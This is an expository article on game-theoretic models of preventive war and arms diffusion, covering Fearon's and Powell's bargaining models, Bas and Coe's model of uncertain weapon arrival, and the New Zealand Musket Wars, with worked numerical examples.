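# Formal models of arms diffusion and preventive war

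## Preventive war and the bargaining model behind it

A preventive war is an attack that one side makes to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The United States could have launched one in 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons and President Harry Truman knew that the Soviet Union was working hard to copy them. In June of that year, Truman wrote a private note about dropping a bomb on Stalin. He did not order an attack, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later. Bas and Coe (2012) open *Arms Diffusion and War* with this episode and ask when it is rational for a side with a military advantage to attack in order to keep it, and when that side does better to wait or let the advantage go.

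Political scientists study preventive war with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Most of their models of preventive war over new weapons concern nuclear proliferation, though Bas and Coe also apply theirs to the spread of muskets among Maori tribes in the early nineteenth century. Diffusion is the general term for the spread of a military technology to a side that lacks it, whether through its own work, foreign help, trade or theft. In this section, A is the side that stands to lose from diffusion and B is the side that may gain the weapon. If B gets it, A's relative power falls and B's rises, so A is called the decliner and B the riser.

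"War" here covers anything from a single air strike on a laboratory to an invasion. Bas and Coe model only decisive wars. In their view, a limited strike would occur for the same reasons, and A would choose whichever option produced more delay relative to its cost.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

A side attacks preemptively when it believes its rival is about to attack. In *Preventive War*, Levy distinguishes preemption from prevention by motive. A preemptor would rather avoid war but thinks one is coming and wants the advantage of striking first, while a preventer wants war now because it expects to be weaker later. Levy lists Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of prevention, since Israel acted against a capability that Iraq might acquire. Who fires first does not determine whether a war is preventive. In Levy's account, German leaders in 1914 wanted a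 war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that it would be blamed.

A declining state faces weaker leverage in every later negotiation, demands that grow with its rival's strength, and perhaps a war on worse terms. In an earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy tied the strength of the preventive motive to how fast leaders expect their state to decline, how far behind they expect it to end up, and how likely they think a later war is. He knows of no case in which this motive was sufficient by itself to cause a war, and he prefers to treat it as one cause among several rather than classify some wars as preventive. The formal models isolate this motive, so a model that predicts an attack captures one reason for war but omits much else that bears on the decision.

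### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute something that yields a benefit in every period, such as territory or influence over a region. The benefit is worth 1 per period. In peace, A gets a share x and B gets the rest, 1 − x. In war, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes the whole benefit from then on. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, in the same units as the benefit. In Bas and Coe's model, both sides bear these costs in every period after the war starts, whoever wins.

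The value of war per period is then

- for A: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA
- for B: 1 − p − cB

A prefers a peaceful share x to war if x is greater than p − cA. B prefers peace if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, or equivalently, if x is less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any division between p − cA and p + cB to war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the combined cost of fighting. Since both costs are positive, the interval always exists.

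If p = 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. These values sum to 0.8 because fighting destroys 0.2 of a stake worth 1. Any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than war would. At a share of 0.6, for instance, A gets 0.6 instead of 0.5, and B gets 0.4 instead of 0.3.

Military superiority gives A no reason to attack in this model. If p rises to 0.8, the range moves up to 0.7–0.9 and A benefits from its advantage through bargaining. Bas and Coe work out how this happens when neither side expects power to change further. War doesn't occur in any of the following cases, where p is again 0.6. If A starts with only 0.4, it can credibly threaten war, which is worth 0.5 to it, and B concedes just enough to raise A's share to 0.5. If A starts with 0.8, B has the credible threat and A's share falls to 0.7. If A starts with between 0.5 and 0.7, neither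 side has a credible threat and the division stays the same.

This is why war needs an explanation. A familiar one, that states fight when they expect to gain more than they lose, is insufficient because a state should also compare war with the deals on offer. In the example, A expects a net gain of 0.5 from war, but the deals are better. Fearon argues that the absence of a world government to stop states from fighting is also an insufficient explanation, since nothing stops them from settling, and settling avoids the losses of war.

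The result rests on three assumptions, which Fearon considers mild. First, there must be some true probability p, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, each side must like a sure half of the stake at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. (If they strictly prefer the sure half, the range gets wider.) Third, the stake must be divisible. This last assumption looks the shakiest, since some stakes, such as a throne, cannot be shared. Fearon replies that states can usually pay for what they cannot split, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisible stakes are not a separate cause of war, and that apparent indivisibility is really a commitment problem.

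A fourth, implicit assumption is that each state acts as a single rational decision-maker. This excludes leaders who misjudge the costs of war or leave others to bear them. Fearon argues that nobody can say how much irrationality explains until it is clear what rational states would do. He does not claim that the excluded cases are rare.

The same arithmetic applies to preemption, where each side gains by striking first. Let A's chance of winning be pf if A strikes first and ps if B does. A will hold back only if its share exceeds pf − cA, and B will hold back only if A's share is below ps + cB. With pf = 0.75, ps = 0.5 and costs of 0.1 each, A needs more than 0.65 but B will accept less than 0.6 at most, so no division satisfies both. In general, peace cannot hold once the advantage of striking first, pf − ps, exceeds the combined costs. Fearon doubts that this case explains many wars. The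 European powers of July 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. More plausibly, a first-strike advantage narrows the range of settlements both sides prefer to war, which makes other causes of war more dangerous. Unlike prevention, preemption does not require either side's power to change over time.

### Two ways for the bargain to fail

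Fearon's first main explanation is private information. Each government knows things about its own forces and willingness to fight that the other does not, and has reasons to lie about them.

Suppose A is unsure how much war would hurt B. A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that cB is 0.3 and a 30 per cent chance that it is 0.1, with p = 0.6 and cA = 0.1 as before. If A demands a share of 0.7, B accepts in either case. If A demands 0.9, B accepts if cB is 0.3 and fights if it is 0.1. The larger demand gives A an average of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, which is better than a certain 0.7. So A rationally runs a 30 per cent risk of a war that both sides would have avoided had A known cB.

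A cannot learn B's costs by asking, because A knows that any B, whatever its costs, would give the answer that leads A to demand least. B can make its words more believable by doing something costly, such as mobilising troops, but this may itself bring war closer.

Private information about strength can work the same way. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at even if it attacked at once, so the two estimates added up to far more than 1. Japan could have corrected the Russian view only by revealing how it meant to fight, which would have spoiled the plan. Fearon admits a weakness in this explanation. If rational leaders often disagreed about strength because of private information, an opponent's tough stand should sometimes lead them to lower their own estimate of victory, but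 he could not name one clear instance in any international crisis.

The second explanation is the commitment problem, on which preventive war depends. A and B may find no bargain that will last even if they agree about p, the costs and each other's motives.

Suppose that p is 0.6 today and will fall to 0.2 once B has the weapon, and that war always costs each side 0.1. Both sides would prefer a permanent share of 0.6 for A to a war today, since A would get 0.6 per period instead of 0.5 and B would get 0.4 instead of 0.3. But once B is armed, war is worth 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7 to B, more than the 0.4 it gets under the agreement. B will then demand a revision, and A will give way until its share is down to 0.3, because war would by then be worth only 0.1 to it. B may sincerely promise today never to do this, but no court or world government will hold it to the promise. Kocher's *Commitment Problems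 and Preventive War* describes both states as wanting such a guarantee and knowing that it would be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

B can still offer A more in the meantime, up to the entire stake. If the shift in power is too large and comes too soon, even that is not enough, and A attacks even if it never expects B to attack. In Fearon's words, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" after the rival has grown. Austria and Germany had this fear before 1914. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and a Russian promise of restraint was not worth proposing because it plainly could not be enforced. Fearon does not blame the war on this logic alone, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. But the preventive motive made them more willing to risk war.

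### Discounting, equilibrium and mixed strategies

A decision about preventive war weighs a cost now against a loss later, so the models need a way to compare the two. They use a discount factor δ, a number below 1 that says how much the next period counts against the present one. With δ = 0.9, a benefit of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one period from now, 0.81 if it comes in two, and about 0.35 if it comes in ten. A benefit of 1 in every period, starting now, is worth

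1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ),

which is 10 when δ = 0.9. In the first example above, war is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to A, and a lasting peace at a share of 0.6 is worth 6.

Fearon subtracts the costs of war only once. A one-time cost of 0.1 would leave A's war worth 5.9. At this discount factor, a cost of 0.1 in every period is equivalent to a one-time cost of 1, so a cost figure from one model cannot be used in another without conversion.

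The lower δ is, the less a distant decline matters and the weaker the case for fighting now. Levy suggests that elected leaders may have short horizons because they answer for a war they start but can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors. He also cites evidence in the other direction. People seem to discount future losses less than future gains, which would lead them to give more weight to a coming decline.

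To predict what A and B will do, modellers look for an equilibrium, a pair of plans such that neither side can do better by changing its own plan while the other side keeps to its plan. This condition alone is too weak because it allows bluffs. A might plan to go to war over any share below 0.65, and B, believing this, might hand over 0.65. Yet if B offered 0.55, A would do better to accept it than to fight for 0.5. Modellers therefore look for a *subgame perfect* equilibrium, in which each side's plan is the best available from every point in the game onwards, including points that the game never reaches. This rules out both A's bluff and B's promise to leave A at 0.6 after arming. Modellers find these equilibria by working backwards. Bas and Coe first solve the situation in which both sides have the weapon, then use the answer to work out what A will do while only A has it.

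Sometimes no pair of fixed plans is stable. Suppose B can arm in secret and A must decide whether to attack without knowing if B has armed. If A were sure to attack, B would not arm, and A would then have no reason to attack. If A were sure not to attack, B would arm, which would give A a reason to attack. The stable solution uses mixed strategies, in which each side chooses among its actions at random with set probabilities. Each side's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between its options, since otherwise the other would settle on one of them and the cycle would start again. The probabilities can represent what a rival is unable to predict, so the model does not require governments to literally choose at random.

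The two features of diffusion that modellers vary are its speed and this kind of secrecy. They measure speed by the arrival probability λ, the chance that a side obtains the technology in the next period. If λ stays at 0.1, B will need ten periods on average; if it stays at 0.5, B will need two. They describe secrecy in terms of observability, which is how likely A is to learn whether B is arming and how far B has got. Truman's government knew that a Soviet programme existed but misjudged how soon it would succeed.

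## Power shifts that both sides can foresee

The simplest models of preventive war leave out the uncertainty about timing that Truman's government faced. Both sides know exactly when A's chance of winning will fall and by how much, they agree about the costs of fighting, and neither has private information. No real government has been this well informed, but the assumption lets modellers test whether a coming shift in power can cause a war by itself, without bluffing or miscalculation.

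*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a historical reason for starting with power shifts that both sides foresee rather than with private information. In the usual models of private information, a state that knew exactly what would satisfy its rival would always concede it, because conceding is better for the state than war. Britain in 1939 does not fit this pattern. Uncertainty about Hitler's aims explains much of the appeasement of the 1930s, but Britain went to war as it grew more certain of those aims. A few days before the war began, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Powell accepts that Germany may still have been unsure in the summer and autumn of 1939 whether Britain would stand firm, but he finds it much harder to explain Germany's air offensive and invasion plans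 of 1940 by such uncertainty.

### The condition for war

Let p be A's chance of winning now and p′ its lower chance in every period from the next one on. A makes the offers: in each period it proposes a division, which B accepts or rejects. After the shift, B will accept any division that gives it at least its war value, 1 − p′ − cB, so A can keep p′ + cB. Before the shift, the most that B can hand over is the whole stake, which is worth 1. The best peace A can hope for is therefore worth

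1 + δ(p′ + cB)/(1 − δ),

and a war today is worth (p − cA)/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives the condition under which A attacks:

p − cA > (1 − δ) + δ(p′ + cB).

Suppose that δ is 0.9, that war costs each side 0.05 per period, and that A's chance of winning will drop from 0.8 to 0.5. War is worth 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 to A, while peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 5.95. To stop A from attacking, B would have to hand over 2.55 in the first period, but only 1 is available. With these costs and this discount factor, if A's chance of winning starts at 0.8, A will accept a fall of almost 0.13 but will attack to prevent a larger one.

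The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars come from disagreement about relative strength, but Fearon cites preventive war as a case where that view misleads. Fearon's example of a declining state that did not fear an attack is the United States in the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States. But Washington would have lost bargaining power, since Iraq would have controlled so much of the oil on which Americans relied.

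A known date also determines when A attacks. Suppose both sides know that B's weapon will be ready in exactly five periods. A loses nothing by postponing the war if it gets at least 0.75 per period while waiting, and B prefers waiting to an immediate war if A takes no more than 0.85. So they bargain peacefully until the last period before the weapon is ready, when A attacks. B's earlier concessions do not deter A, because A has already enjoyed them and loses none of them by fighting. If the weapon instead arrives at a random time, neither side can identify this last period in advance.

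Fearon's original version makes A quicker to attack. In his model B makes the offers, and A pays the cost of war only once, an amount that can be written kA. With A as the decliner, his condition becomes

δ(1 − p′) − (1 − p) > kA(1 − δ)².

The left side is the growth in B's chance of winning, with the future chance discounted. The right side is very small because, at δ = 0.9, the factor (1 − δ)² reduces A's cost to a hundredth. A one-off cost of 0.5 is equivalent to the 0.05 per period used above, and with that cost A attacks if its chance of winning will fall from 0.8 by more than about 0.03. B's cost of war does not appear in the condition. Because B makes the offers, it can hold A to A's war value and keep everything that peace saves. In the first version A keeps those savings after the shift, so it tolerates a fall more than four times as large. It isn't obvious which order of offers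 better describes two governments in a crisis, so the models are a poor guide to small shifts, but the drop from 0.8 to 0.5 leads to war under both.

Fearon suggests that B might avoid being attacked by giving away or limiting some of the sources of its new strength. He reads the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let others gain too, which reduced their reason to attack it. Bas and Coe doubt that such transfers would help with an important new weapon. A transfer made before B has the weapon leaves the coming shift in place, so A would soon demand another, and the total could threaten B's survival. Once B has the weapon, A can no longer force B to transfer anything. A also has a commitment problem. In Fearon's model, if A could commit to fighting after the shift rather than accepting B's larger demands, it would keep its bargaining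 power and have no need to attack now.

### Powell's general argument

Powell treats preventive war as one case of a wider problem. Two parties divide a stream of benefits and cannot bind themselves to future divisions. Either can use force to secure an expected share of the stream, but using force destroys some of the benefits. The share that each could secure by force changes over time. Powell (2004) found that bargaining breaks down for the same basic reason in existing models of coups, secessionist civil wars and inefficient efforts to insulate policies from political opponents.

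Let T be the value of the whole stream, 1/(1 − δ), and let MA(t) and MB(t) be what A and B could get by fighting at time t. In the next period B can secure MB(t+1) for itself, so no promise to take less is believable. The most it can offer A now is the whole current stake plus what would be left over later, 1 + δ[T − MB(t+1)]. If MA(t) is larger than this, A fights. Rearranging the terms gives

δMB(t+1) − MB(t) > T − [MA(t) + MB(t)].

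The left side measures the growth in what B can take by force, and the right side is what a war would destroy. In the example, the drop in A's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.5 raises B's war value from 1.5 to 4.5. The left side is 0.9 × 4.5 − 1.5 = 2.55 and the right side is 10 − 7.5 − 1.5 = 1, so A attacks. As δ approaches 1, the condition becomes that A attacks if its chance of winning will fall by more than cA + cB in a single period.

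Powell also applies the inequality to preemption, where a side that keeps negotiating shifts power to its rival by leaving it the advantage of striking first. He applies it too to disputes over things that make their owner stronger, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. In a later model of Fearon's that Powell discusses, a side whose power grows smoothly with its territory takes land piece by piece, and its rival never finds it worthwhile to fight. War becomes possible if one piece, such as a mountain pass, causes a jump in power, as a first nuclear weapon seems to. In that model even a tiny jump can be enough, because a one-off cost of war becomes negligible beside the whole stream of benefits as δ approaches 1. Powell shows that if fighting permanently destroys a fraction d of the stake, only a jump of at least d/(1 − d) is sure to bring war, or about 0.11 when d is 0.1.

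The shift in power can also occur inside A. Suppose that A would win a war with probability 0.8 and that fighting destroys a tenth of the stake. A's government keeps four-fifths of whatever A gets if it stays in office and one-fifth if it loses office. Its chance of staying in office is 50 per cent under peace and 90 per cent if A wins a war, so its expected share of what A gets is 0.5 under peace and 0.74 after a victory. War is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.74, or about 0.53, to the government, while peace is worth only 0.5 even if B hands over the entire stake. The government therefore attacks, although A as a whole would do better to settle. The opposition would also gain from a settlement, but it can't credibly promise to compensate the government after taking office.

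Powell describes another reason for war, which requires no shift in power. The models usually count the losses from fighting but treat the forces that deter an attack as free. Suppose A can keep 0.8 of the stake forever, but only by spending 0.1 on its forces in every period. Peace is then worth 0.7 per period. If war is worth 0.75 and victory would remove the need for those forces, A prefers war. President Dwight Eisenhower seems to have considered something like this in a 1953 letter to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles. He apparently believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but worried that paying for deterrence indefinitely might "drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship, and that his government might have to consider starting a war at the best available moment.

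### Slow declines

Powell calls the dangerous case "large, rapid shifts", and readers often take him to mean that slow shifts are safe. Dividing the fall from 0.8 to 0.5 into six steps of 0.05 seems to support this reading, because B can then give A the whole stake in each of six periods instead of one. Those six periods are worth about 4.69 to A, and the rest of the peace, at 0.55 per period, adds about 2.92. Peace is therefore worth about 7.61 to A and war 7.5, so A does not attack.

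But if A starts at 0.85 and declines in the same steps to the same final level, it does attack. The table gives A's two options at each point in the decline. Each peace value is 1 plus 0.9 times the value in the row below it, except in the last row, where the decline is over.

| A's chance of winning | Value of war now | Best value of peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 8.00 | 7.85 |
| 0.80 | 7.50 | 7.61 |
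| 0.75 | 7.00 | 7.34 |
| 0.70 | 6.50 | 7.05 |
| 0.65 | 6.00 | 6.72 |
| 0.60 | 5.50 | 6.36 |
| 0.55 | 5.00 | 5.95 |
| 0.50 | 4.50 | 5.50 |

Each step is 0.05, half the joint cost of war of 0.10, and none satisfies Powell's inequality. For the step from 0.85 to 0.80, the left side is 0.35 and the right side is 1. A attacks because of all seven steps together. If something delayed the attack by one period, A would be at 0.80 and would no longer want to fight.

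The original condition can be extended to cover this case. If the decline takes n periods and ends at p′, A can get at most the whole stake for n periods and p′ + cB afterwards, so peace cannot hold when

p − cA > 1 − δⁿ(1 − p′ − cB).

With n = 1 this is the original condition. With n = 7, the left side is 0.80 and the right side is about 0.785. B's eventual war value is 0.45 per period. B can't claim this for seven periods, but it is still worth about 0.215 per period today. A will accept no less than its war value of 0.80, which leaves only 0.20 for B.

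Krainin (2015) derives a general sufficient condition for war and concludes that relatively slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war, and that war may come only after a delay, as with the weapon that both sides know will be ready in five periods. He aims to connect bargaining models with power transition theory, an older body of work linking major wars to long-term changes in the relative strength of states. His conclusions are consistent with Powell's mathematics, because Powell proved that bargaining fails if his inequality holds at some point on every path that avoids waste, but not that peace is safe if the inequality never holds.

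Whether a decline is slow enough to avoid war depends partly on A's patience. At δ = 0.9, A would accept a decline from 0.85 to 0.5 in twenty equal steps. A more patient A, with δ = 0.98, would attack, even though each step is less than a fifth of the joint cost of war. In these models, the same rate of decline is also more dangerous when A starts out stronger. An A that begins at 0.8 and loses 0.3 in equal steps attacks if the decline takes five periods or fewer, while one that begins at 0.5 and loses the same amount attacks only if it takes two or fewer. The stronger A is at the start, the more it can expect from war and the less B has left to offer it.

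The peaceful result at 0.80 is fragile. It requires B to give up the whole stake for six periods. If B had to keep a tenth of the stake to survive, peace would be worth only 7.14 to A, and A would attack. A would also attack if B made the offers. A's war value falls from 7.5 to 7.0 after one step, and B would concede no more than 7.0 in the next period. To prevent a war today, B would have to hand over 7.5 − 0.9 × 7.0 = 1.2, which is more than the whole stake.

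### When the decline has to be estimated

Bas and Coe criticise the earlier models for treating shifts in power as certain and perfectly anticipated. In practice A acts on a forecast that may be wrong, so it may attack to prevent a shift that would never have come or do nothing before a large one.

Bas and Schub (2017), in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, build a model in which each state estimates future power shifts from its own and its rival's past and present capabilities, and revises its estimate as new information comes in. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in models with perfect foresight, so Bas and Schub conclude that the earlier models predict too much war. They single out the "window of opportunity", when the balance of power suddenly moves in one side's favour. If that side knew its advantage was about to disappear, it would have a strong reason to use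 it at once. When it has to estimate how long the advantage will last, it threatens peace less than the older theories suggest.

A variation on the numbers above shows how much such doubt can matter. Suppose A's chance of winning has just jumped from 0.5 to 0.8. If A is certain that it will drop back in the next period, A faces the original one-step fall and attacks. If A instead sees a one-in-three chance of a drop back and otherwise expects to stay at 0.8 for good, peace is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (5.5/3 + 8.5 × 2/3) = 7.75, so A does not attack. It attacks only if it thinks the chance of a drop is above about 43 per cent.

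Uncertainty can also lead to war. In this example, A would never attack if it knew its advantage was permanent, but it would if it saw an even chance of losing that advantage. The claim that uncertainty favours peace therefore has to rest on how states form their estimates over many cases. Bas and Schub report that tests on power shifts and interstate wars support their model. Such evidence is hard to produce because, as Bell and Johnson (2015) point out in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, a proper test needs a measure of the shifts that leaders expected, which observed power alone does not provide.

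A power shift is harder to forecast when it comes from a new weapon than when it comes from economic or conventional military growth. Bas and Schub see applications of their result to nuclear proliferation, but a state's past capabilities are a poor predictor of when it will get its first bomb, because an unfinished weapons programme adds little to its fighting strength. To forecast the shift, A has to judge how likely the programme is to succeed in each period.

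## Weapons that arrive by chance while one side holds a monopoly

In Bas and Coe's model, A already has the new weapon, B does not, and B has a probability λ of getting it in each period. For example, λ could be the chance that a ship carrying muskets lands near a Maori tribe in a given year, or that a bomb programme solves its last technical problem.

### The order of moves

A's chance of winning a war is p10 while only A has the weapon and p11 once both sides have it. The first digit stands for A and the second for B, and a 1 means that side has the weapon. The fall from p10 to p11 is the same power shift as the fall from p to p′ in the previous section.

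The two sides take turns proposing a division of the stake, one proposal per period. The side that receives a proposal can accept it, reject it and keep the existing division, or go to war. War ends the game. If there is no war, B may get the weapon by chance before the next period begins. B makes the first proposal, so A can respond by attacking before B has had any chance to get the weapon. If A went first, it would have to wait a period before it could attack, and this delay might save B. Bas and Coe regard that possibility as an artefact of turn-taking.

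Both sides know all the quantities in the model, including λ. The only thing they don't know is how the draws will turn out.

The model treats λ as fixed, so B cannot abandon its programme and A cannot slow it down. Bas and Coe defend this assumption for cases that meet two conditions. The first is that the weapon is worth more to B than it costs, as muskets were to Maori tribes, who could buy them with goods they had in abundance. The second is that the two sides cannot monitor an agreement not to arm, as the United States could not have done with the Soviet Union in the 1940s. Where both conditions hold, B will always try to get the weapon, so its decision needs no explaining. The model therefore excludes cases where B gives up under threat or hides the existence of its programme. Bas and Coe also assume that A cannot offset the shift in power by building more of its older weapons, arguing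 that a shift large enough to cause war is too large to offset this way.

They do allow A's monopoly to help B get the weapon sooner. Once A has the weapon, B is at least as likely to get it as before, because B then knows that it can be built and can try to steal the design.

### The condition for an attack

Solving the model backwards starts with the case where both sides are armed. Nothing changes after that, so the ordinary bargaining range applies, with p11 in place of p, and a share outside the range moves at once to its nearer end (Proposition 1). If A held the whole stake before B armed, it therefore keeps p11 + cB afterwards. The accepted manuscript prints the lower end of the range as p10 − cA, but this is a slip, since the proof gives p11 − cA.

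The best peace A can hope for is to hold the whole stake until B succeeds and p11 + cB from then on. Let V be the value of that peace to A. A gets 1 now. In the next period, B has the weapon with probability λ, and otherwise A is back where it started:

V = 1 + δ[λ(p11 + cB)/(1 − δ) + (1 − λ)V].

A attacks if war, which is worth (p10 − cA)/(1 − δ), is better than V. Solving for V and rearranging gives Proposition 2. There is war if

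p10 − cA + [δ/(1 − δ)]λ(p10 − p11 − cA − cB) > 1.

If the left side is 1 or less, some division exists that both sides prefer to war, and they settle on it immediately.

The inequality compares A's gain from waiting one more period with its expected loss. If A waits, it can hold the whole stake for that period instead of getting p10 − cA from war, a gain of 1 − (p10 − cA). But it runs a risk λ of losing its advantage for good, and would then get p11 + cB in every later period instead of p10 − cA. A attacks when the expected loss is larger than the gain.

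Suppose that p10 is 0.8, p11 is 0.5, δ is 0.95 and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05 per period. A gains 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 by waiting. If B succeeds, A loses 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.2 in every period after the current one, which is worth 0.2 × 19 = 3.8 today. A therefore attacks if 3.8λ is greater than 0.25, that is, if λ is above about 6.6 per cent. War is worth 15 to A, while the best peace is worth about 15.6 at λ = 5 per cent, so there is peace, and about 14.1 at λ = 10 per cent, so A attacks.

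The same fall from 0.8 to 0.5 led to war in the previous section, where δ was 0.9 and B was certain to have the weapon in the next period. Proposition 2 reduces to the condition used there when λ is 1. If the weapon's arrival is uncertain and δ is still 0.9, A accepts the risk of this fall as long as λ is below about 14 per cent.

A shift smaller than the combined costs of war never causes an attack. If p10 − p11 is less than cA + cB, the term multiplied by λ is negative, so the left side is less than p10 − cA, which is less than 1. Because p11 + cB is then larger than p10 − cA, A does better living with an armed B than fighting today, even if B is certain to arm tomorrow.

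The table changes one feature of the example at a time. Its last column gives 1/λ, the average number of periods B would take to get the weapon if λ were at the threshold.

| Change to the example | A attacks if λ is above | Average wait for B's weapon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% | 15 periods |
| Smaller shift (p11 = 0.6) | 13.2% | 8 periods |
| Costlier war (0.1 for each side) | 15.8% | 6 periods |
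| Less patient A (δ = 0.9) | 13.9% | 7 periods |
| Stronger A, same shift (0.9 to 0.6) | 3.9% | 25 periods |
| Very costly war (0.15 for each side) | never | – |

It can be rational for A to attack a rival whose weapon is, on average, fifteen or even twenty-five periods away, because A would lose its advantage permanently and gains only a little from each period of waiting. The result also depends on A being able to win a war that settles the dispute for good. If B could rebuild after its defeat, war would be worth less to A and all the thresholds would be higher.

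If λ is constant, A either attacks at once or never attacks, because it faces the same choice in every period until B succeeds.

A responds to the chance of a shift, not to the shift itself. Bas and Coe therefore expect wars to be correlated with large changes in the balance of power, but they do not expect each war to come just before such a change, the way it does in Powell's models.

The basic model contains only one new weapon. In an appendix, Bas and Coe let new technologies keep arriving, each of which resets the balance at random, so an advantage may pass from one side to the other and back. They could not solve this version with a formula, so they simulated it for many combinations of costs, discount factors and arrival rates. A side attacks when the current balance is far enough in its favour. The faster new technologies arrive, the smaller the advantage needed for an attack, because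 the side that holds it expects to lose it sooner.

### When success becomes more likely over time

A weapons programme is usually more likely to succeed in its fifth year than in its first, because engineers learn from their failures, factories get built and spies send back more documents. Bas and Coe therefore let λ rise for a number of periods and then level off, instead of holding it constant. In Proposition 4, they prove that if the shift is larger than the combined costs of war, the value of war relative to peace keeps growing for A as long as λ is rising and B has not yet succeeded.

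Suppose that λ is 1 per cent in the first period of the example and rises by one percentage point in each period. A's threshold is still 6.6 per cent. For six periods A gains more by waiting than it risks, and in the seventh, when λ reaches 7 per cent, it attacks. But B has about a 19 per cent chance of getting the weapon at some point in those six periods, and if that happens A no longer has a reason to attack.

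So B may succeed before A attacks, even if A intends to attack should the danger grow. Observers might then conclude that A was never willing to fight, since it let B arm without a fight. Bas and Coe offer this as an alternative to the usual explanation, that war was too costly for A to consider. Their model is hard to refute with a single case, however, because both explanations predict peace until B succeeds. They differ only over what A would have done if B had taken longer.

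### Why B hides its progress

When success may take many periods, B's secrecy matters even if A knows that B has a programme, because B can still hide how close it is to a weapon. In models that give B a single attempt, B has no progress to hide, so it gains nothing from secrecy once A has found out about the programme.

Bas and Coe compare two extremes. If A can see everything B does, it can tell when B has reached the last step, because it knows the steps from its own experience. At that point λ is 1, and if A is ever going to attack, it attacks then, so B fights a war without getting the weapon. If A can see nothing, it has to estimate λ from the difficulty of the technology and its knowledge of B's industry and science. The harder the weapon is to build, the wider the range of dates A considers possible, and the lower λ is in any one period.

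In the example, suppose A thinks B is equally likely to succeed in any of the next 20 periods. The chance of success is 1/20 in the first period and, if B has not yet succeeded, 1/19 in the second. The chance passes A's threshold in the sixth period, when it reaches 1/15. By then, B has had a 25 per cent chance of getting the weapon. If A instead thinks success is equally likely in any of the next 40 periods, A waits until the 26th, and B has a chance of more than 60 per cent of getting the weapon before then.

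Secrecy does not help every B. If A thinks the weapon will take ten periods at most, λ is already 10 per cent in the first period and A attacks immediately. If B in fact needed all ten periods, it would have done better to let A watch its progress, because A would then have put off the war until the end. Hiding progress helps B when A believes the weapon is hard to build, but it can be disastrous when A believes it is easy.

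Bas and Coe explain why A would ignore an announcement from B that its progress is slow. B wants to avoid an attack, so it would make the same announcement if its progress were fast. Inspections can inform A because a fast B cannot pass for a slow one when inspected. A slow B may therefore need to open its laboratories to prevent an attack, while a fast B should reveal its progress late or not at all. If A can see B's progress only imperfectly, it has to decide how much to trust the signals it receives, which requires a different kind of model.

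### The Musket Wars

Bas and Coe's example of an attack by the side with the monopoly comes from New Zealand. In the early nineteenth century, European trading and whaling ships began visiting the northern coast in growing numbers. The tribes there bought muskets from them, then raided tribes to the south that had none. Most of the fighting was between 1818 and 1840, according to Te Ara, the online encyclopedia of New Zealand. NZHistory's *Musket wars* puts Maori deaths in the tens of thousands, and Bas and Coe cite estimates that the wars reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter. Earlier fighting between tribes had usually been brief, local and confined to the summer.

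Superior weapons alone would not explain this in a bargaining model, since a tribe with muskets could have demanded land or tribute from its neighbours instead of fighting them. Bas and Coe argue that the advantage was temporary. The ships would soon call at other harbours, and a tribe that had submitted under threat would take back what it had given up once it had its own muskets. War also placed little burden on the attackers, because muskets let them kill from a distance and potatoes, another European import, fed war parties on long journeys.

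Bas and Coe match the case to one of their numerical examples, in which p10 is 0.9, p11 is 0.5, λ is 0.2, costs are 0.1 each and δ is 0.9. The left side of Proposition 2 is then 0.8 + 9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.16, so A attacks. These numbers are illustrative and were not estimated from Maori history.

The early fighting does not fit a sudden jump in power. In 1807 or 1808, at Moremonui, a Ngāpuhi war party with muskets lost to Ngāti Whātua, who had only traditional weapons but laid a good ambush. According to Radio New Zealand's programme *The Musket Wars*, the party had only a handful of muskets. Ships sold few at first, and many of the guns did not fire or blew up in the user's face. Te Ara notes that weapons and strategy changed over several decades. The model can fit this history if the advantage became large only once a tribe had many working muskets, but then the monopoly began after the first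 purchase.

The northern tribes may not have fought for the reason the model gives. Bas and Coe infer the motive from the circumstances and do not quote any Maori leader who feared that a neighbour would soon be armed. According to NZHistory's *End of the wars*, the historian Angela Ballara places the wars in a long tradition of relations between tribes in which conquest was already an accepted way of gaining land. The same page supports her reading with the example of the Ngāpuhi leader Hongi, who sought *utu*, or redress, for an earlier battle. Trade was another motive. Keane writes in *Musket wars* that Te Rauparaha of Ngāti Toa wanted to control the greenstone of the South Island, where he and his allies attacked from 1827.

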